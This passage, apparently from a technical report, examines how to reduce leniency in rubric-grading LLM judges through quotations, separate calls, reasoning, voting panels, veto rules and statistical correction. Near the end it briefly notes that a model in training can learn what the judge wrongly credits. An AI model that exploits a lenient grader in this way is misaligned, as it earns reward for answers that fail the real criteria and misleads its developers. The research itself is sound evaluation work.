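The RULERS comparison also doesn't show whether quotations reduced false credit, because it used scores for whole texts. The last stage of RULERS adjusts these scores to match 200 human-marked examples, which could hide a general tendency to give too much credit, with or without quotations.

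Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, come closer to measuring both kinds of error. Their judge compared answers with source passages and reported mistakes. When they numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for each reported mistake, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real mistakes found fell by only 0.5 points. They introduced the numbering and the citation requirement together, so either could be responsible.

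The citations in that test supported complaints, so they are closer to evidence for "not met" than for "met". If judges make any kind of claim less freely when they have to cite something for it, requiring quotations for "met" should reduce false credit. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on rubric items.

An experiment to settle the question would have one judge mark the same answers in five ways:

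- with an ordinary prompt
- with a strict definition of "met" and no quotations
- with a written explanation about as long as the quotations would be
- with one checked quotation for each criterion
- with a checked quotation for each element, and a program to combine the results

Quoting also makes the judge write more before its verdict, which could change the verdict by itself. The explanation version controls for this. The strict version would show whether quoting does more than raise the judge's threshold for credit, which a change of wording can do more simply.

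The test answers should include complete ones, paraphrases, and copies with one element removed, hedged or altered. People should then confirm the correct verdict on each criterion. Researchers should report false positive and false negative rates separately for each kind of edit, and count failed quotation checks as a third outcome. If two versions of the judge marked different items, each would need about 290 unmet criteria to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Marking the same items with every version would usually require fewer. The test would also need many met criteria, or it could miss cases where the quotation rule takes away deserved credit.

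## Does it help to judge items separately, ask for reasoning or combine verdicts?

Developers can also change the marking procedure without changing the rubric or the definition of "met". The judge can mark one criterion per call instead of the whole rubric, write out its reasoning before each verdict, or mark the same criterion several times so that a program can combine the verdicts. Separate calls and reasoning greatly raised accuracy in some tests, but separate calls made little difference in others. Combining verdicts removes random mistakes but leaves most of the leniency that the verdicts share.

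### One criterion per call, with reasons

Pan and colleagues tested separate calls and reasoning in one experiment, using a sample of RUBRICEVAL, their set of disputed instruction-following criteria. Two judges marked the sample in four ways, and the table gives their balanced accuracy.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole rubric in one call, reasoning first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
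| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion per call, reasoning first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Asking GPT-4.1 for reasoning added about 7 points, and judging each item in a separate call added about 12, with or without the other change. With both changes, the sum of its false positive and false negative rates fell from 73 points to 36. The results don't give the two rates separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a drop in false credit.

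A second test compared three judges' scores for the same answers on CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. When the judges scored the whole rubric at once without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they judged each item in a separate call and gave reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, so the spread fell from 25 points to 12. GPT-4o's score must have dropped by at least 6 points and GPT-5.1's must have risen by at least 7. The new procedure may therefore have made one judge less lenient and another less overly strict, although judges can also converge on a wrong score.

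Pan and colleagues built RUBRICEVAL in a way that favours separate calls. The labels for its easy part are verdicts that four models, including GPT-4.1, agreed on when they judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on this part in separate calls and 79.8% with whole rubrics, but the higher score largely measures its agreement with its own earlier verdicts. On the hard part, which two other models labelled, the gap was much smaller, at 63.2% to 59.0%. Qwen2.5-32B had no role in the labelling, and separate calls with reasoning raised its score by 10.8 points on the easy part and 5.2 on the hard part.

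Criteria about system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, were also an exception within the hard part. On these, both judges did better with the whole rubric when they reasoned first (67.4% versus 63.2% for GPT-4.1).

Asking for reasoning may help current judges less, because most leading models now reason before answering by default, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B do so only when the prompt asks for it. The reasoning also has to come before the verdict to affect it.

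### Why separate calls matter more in some tests

Peng and colleagues varied the number of criteria per call on a fixed 20% of RuVerBench. The table shows how many points balanced accuracy changed, compared with one criterion per call, for five of their six judges.

| Judge | Research reports, 2 per call | Research reports, 4 per call | Coding records, 2 per call | Coding records, 4 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
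| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 |

Batching did little harm on research reports but a great deal on coding records. Mahmoud and colleagues also found little effect. Their judges marked whole rubrics in one call, explaining each verdict before giving it. Switching to one criterion per call on medical answers that experts had marked changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive judges both ways on nine sets of human-marked material, and the choice changed none of their main conclusions.

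Length most likely explains the difference. A judge with four criteria has to search a long coding record for evidence on all of them in one pass. Medical answers are far shorter, so the evidence is easier to find.

Formatting errors may also contribute to the losses on coding records. Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts when their program couldn't read a judge's reply, so one garbled reply to a batch can make every verdict in it random. Kimi K2.6's loss of 31.3 points would lower its full-benchmark score of 84.3 to about 53, barely above chance. The coding subset is also small, which makes the results erratic. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four.

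A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint marking on HealthBench. When Qwen3-32B marked the whole rubric at once instead of each criterion separately, its verdict changed on 11.3% of the criteria, and only 36% of the answers kept all their verdicts. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same procedure agreed at least 98% of the time. But the judge's agreement with the reference, GPT-4.1, fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. If both figures cover the same criteria, about 6.4% of the verdicts went from right to wrong and 4.9% went from wrong to right. Two smaller judges agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they marked the whole rubric at once.

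The same paper shows that reordering the criteria can flip a verdict. If the shop's rubric always lists the refund criterion last, the verdict on that criterion may depend partly on the ones before it. A developer who can't afford separate calls could shuffle the order and see which verdicts change. Separate calls multiply the number of requests, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises by much less. It makes sense to start with long records and the most heavily weighted criteria.

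### Asking the same judge again

Language models can give different verdicts on the same item, so a developer may ask several times and take the majority. If each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number $k$ of votes is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Majority voting strengthens whichever verdict the judge already tends to give. Suppose a judge credits the sealed-box answer, which meets the refund criterion, 80% of the time. With three votes, it credits the answer 90% of the time, and with nine votes, 98%. If the judge also wrongly credits the hedged answer ("probably", "about a month") 80% of the time, the same votes raise that false credit to 90% and then 98%.

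The results on RuVerBench fit this. On coding records, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and Peng and colleagues suggest starting in that range.

GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Over nine runs, it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria. A single vote got 10.5% of these verdicts right, and a majority of five got 4.4%. (A majority of nine got none right, but that follows from the way the researchers picked out these criteria.)

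Repeated votes from one model may add even less than these results suggest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated samples, where 1 means the samples are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, which asks judges to choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%. These weren't rubric verdicts, but voting will help just as little when a judge misreads a criterion the same way every time.

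### Asking different judges

Different models should make more varied mistakes. Peng and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of three leading judges (16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records), which allows a rough estimate of how well a majority vote would work. If each judge errs on 8% of items and any two share 16.1% of their combined errors, then any two are both wrong on about 2.2% of items. The majority would be wrong on between 2.2% and 6.7% of items, depending on how often all three judges are wrong together. That is better than a single judge's 8%, but if the errors were independent, the figure would be about 1.8%.

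Other studies express this loss as a number of effective votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between judges, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation there was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model family did not fully explain the shared errors, and its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Under the formula for effective votes, adding judges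 can never raise the total above $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation, so at a correlation of 0.36 the limit is about 2.8 independent votes.

Pan and colleagues compared the verdicts of four models from four companies with human labels on rubric items. When all four models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9%. A panel may therefore be more useful for finding doubtful items than for settling them. A developer could accept unanimous verdicts and send the other items to a stronger judge or a person.

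A cheaper version of this idea uses one fast judge and passes only its less confident verdicts to a second. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with classifier-like judges first and inexpensive language models second. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, the combination beat the strongest single judge by at most 2.7 points. The second judge often repeated the first one's mistakes, so the main benefit was lower cost.

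### When one objection is enough

The rule for combining votes can also make a panel stricter. In the next table, three judges each credit 95% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones.

| Rule | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 30% | 95% |
| Two of three must say "met", independent errors | 22% | 99% |
| All three must say "met", independent errors | 3% | 86% |
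| Either rule, identical errors | 30% | 95% |

Under a unanimity rule, an item gets credit only if every judge marks it as met. If the judges' errors are independent, this removes nearly all the false credit but also a good deal of correct credit. If the judges always make the same mistakes, combining their verdicts changes nothing.

Jain and colleagues (October 2025) tested a veto on a panel of very lenient judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, giving a verdict on each piece as a whole. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The prompt told the judges to write an analysis before each verdict, but most still approved over 96% of the valid feedback and caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, so reasoning alone didn't prevent the leniency. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid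 feedback, at 53.5%, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The best veto rule, which rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges objected, caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have done very well, because the 14 judges unanimously approved more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently missed 80% of it, all 14 would have missed only about 4%.

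Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points. After the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. (Before the repair, when 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, the majority's largest error was 14.8.)

They then used a regression to correct for the judges' leniency. It assumes that each judge's true and false positive rates are the same for every model's feedback, so the score-inflation formula predicts the share that each judge will approve. The regression finds the true shares and judges' rates that best fit all 196 combinations of model and judge, while keeping them close to the human labels where those exist. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback,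 it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five models' feedback, its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

Fitting on five models requires nearly 5,000 labelled pieces of feedback, which is a lot of work for most developers. It also leaves only one of the six labelled models for testing, so the 1.2 points is an average over six single-model tests, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results. The veto also relied on human labels, because the researchers used them to choose the four-vote threshold.

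### Correcting the average

With a single judge, the correction needs no regression. It is the formula for score inflation, solved for the true share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.30 gave the shop's first chatbot a measured score of 0.69. The correction gives (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 0.60, the share of criteria the chatbot truly met. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

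The developer has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to choose the calibration set that narrows it. The interval's width depends heavily on the number of unmet criteria in the sample. If the shop estimated the 30% false positive rate from only 40 unmet criteria, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the corrected score a range of about 51% to 69%.

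The correction also becomes unstable when the judge credits met and unmet criteria at nearly the same rate. Fiedler shows that errors in the estimated rates grow in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR). With the shop's judge, an error of one point in the measured share moves the corrected share by about 1.5 points. In Fiedler's biology example, where the gap between the rates was 0.09 for one model, the same error would move the corrected share by about 11 points.

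Correcting scores for the judge's errors can also make a comparison worse if the error rates differ between systems. The two chatbots had true scores of 60% and 50% but measured scores of 61% and 67.5%, and the judge's false positive rate was 10% for the first and 40% for the second. If the shop corrects both scores using the average false positive rate of 25%, they become 51% and 61%, and the worse chatbot's lead grows from 6.5 points to about 9. The shop would need a separate calibration set for each chatbot, and a new one whenever either chatbot or the judge changes. The regression by Jain and colleagues also assumes stable error rates.

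Even when the rates are right, the correction fixes only the average. If the first chatbot is judged on 100 rubric items, the judge credits 57 of the 60 it met and 12 of the 40 it didn't. The formula recovers the correct total of 60 but can't identify the 12 false credits, so it doesn't help a customer who received the 60-day answer or a developer who wants to filter out bad answers.

Such a correction doesn't help with training either. The kind of training Mahmoud and colleagues used compares answers to the same question, and applying the same correction to all of them doesn't change their order, so an answer that ranked first because of a false credit still ranks first. The judge's error rates can also shift as the model learns what the judge wrongly credits, so a correction calibrated at the start would become less accurate.
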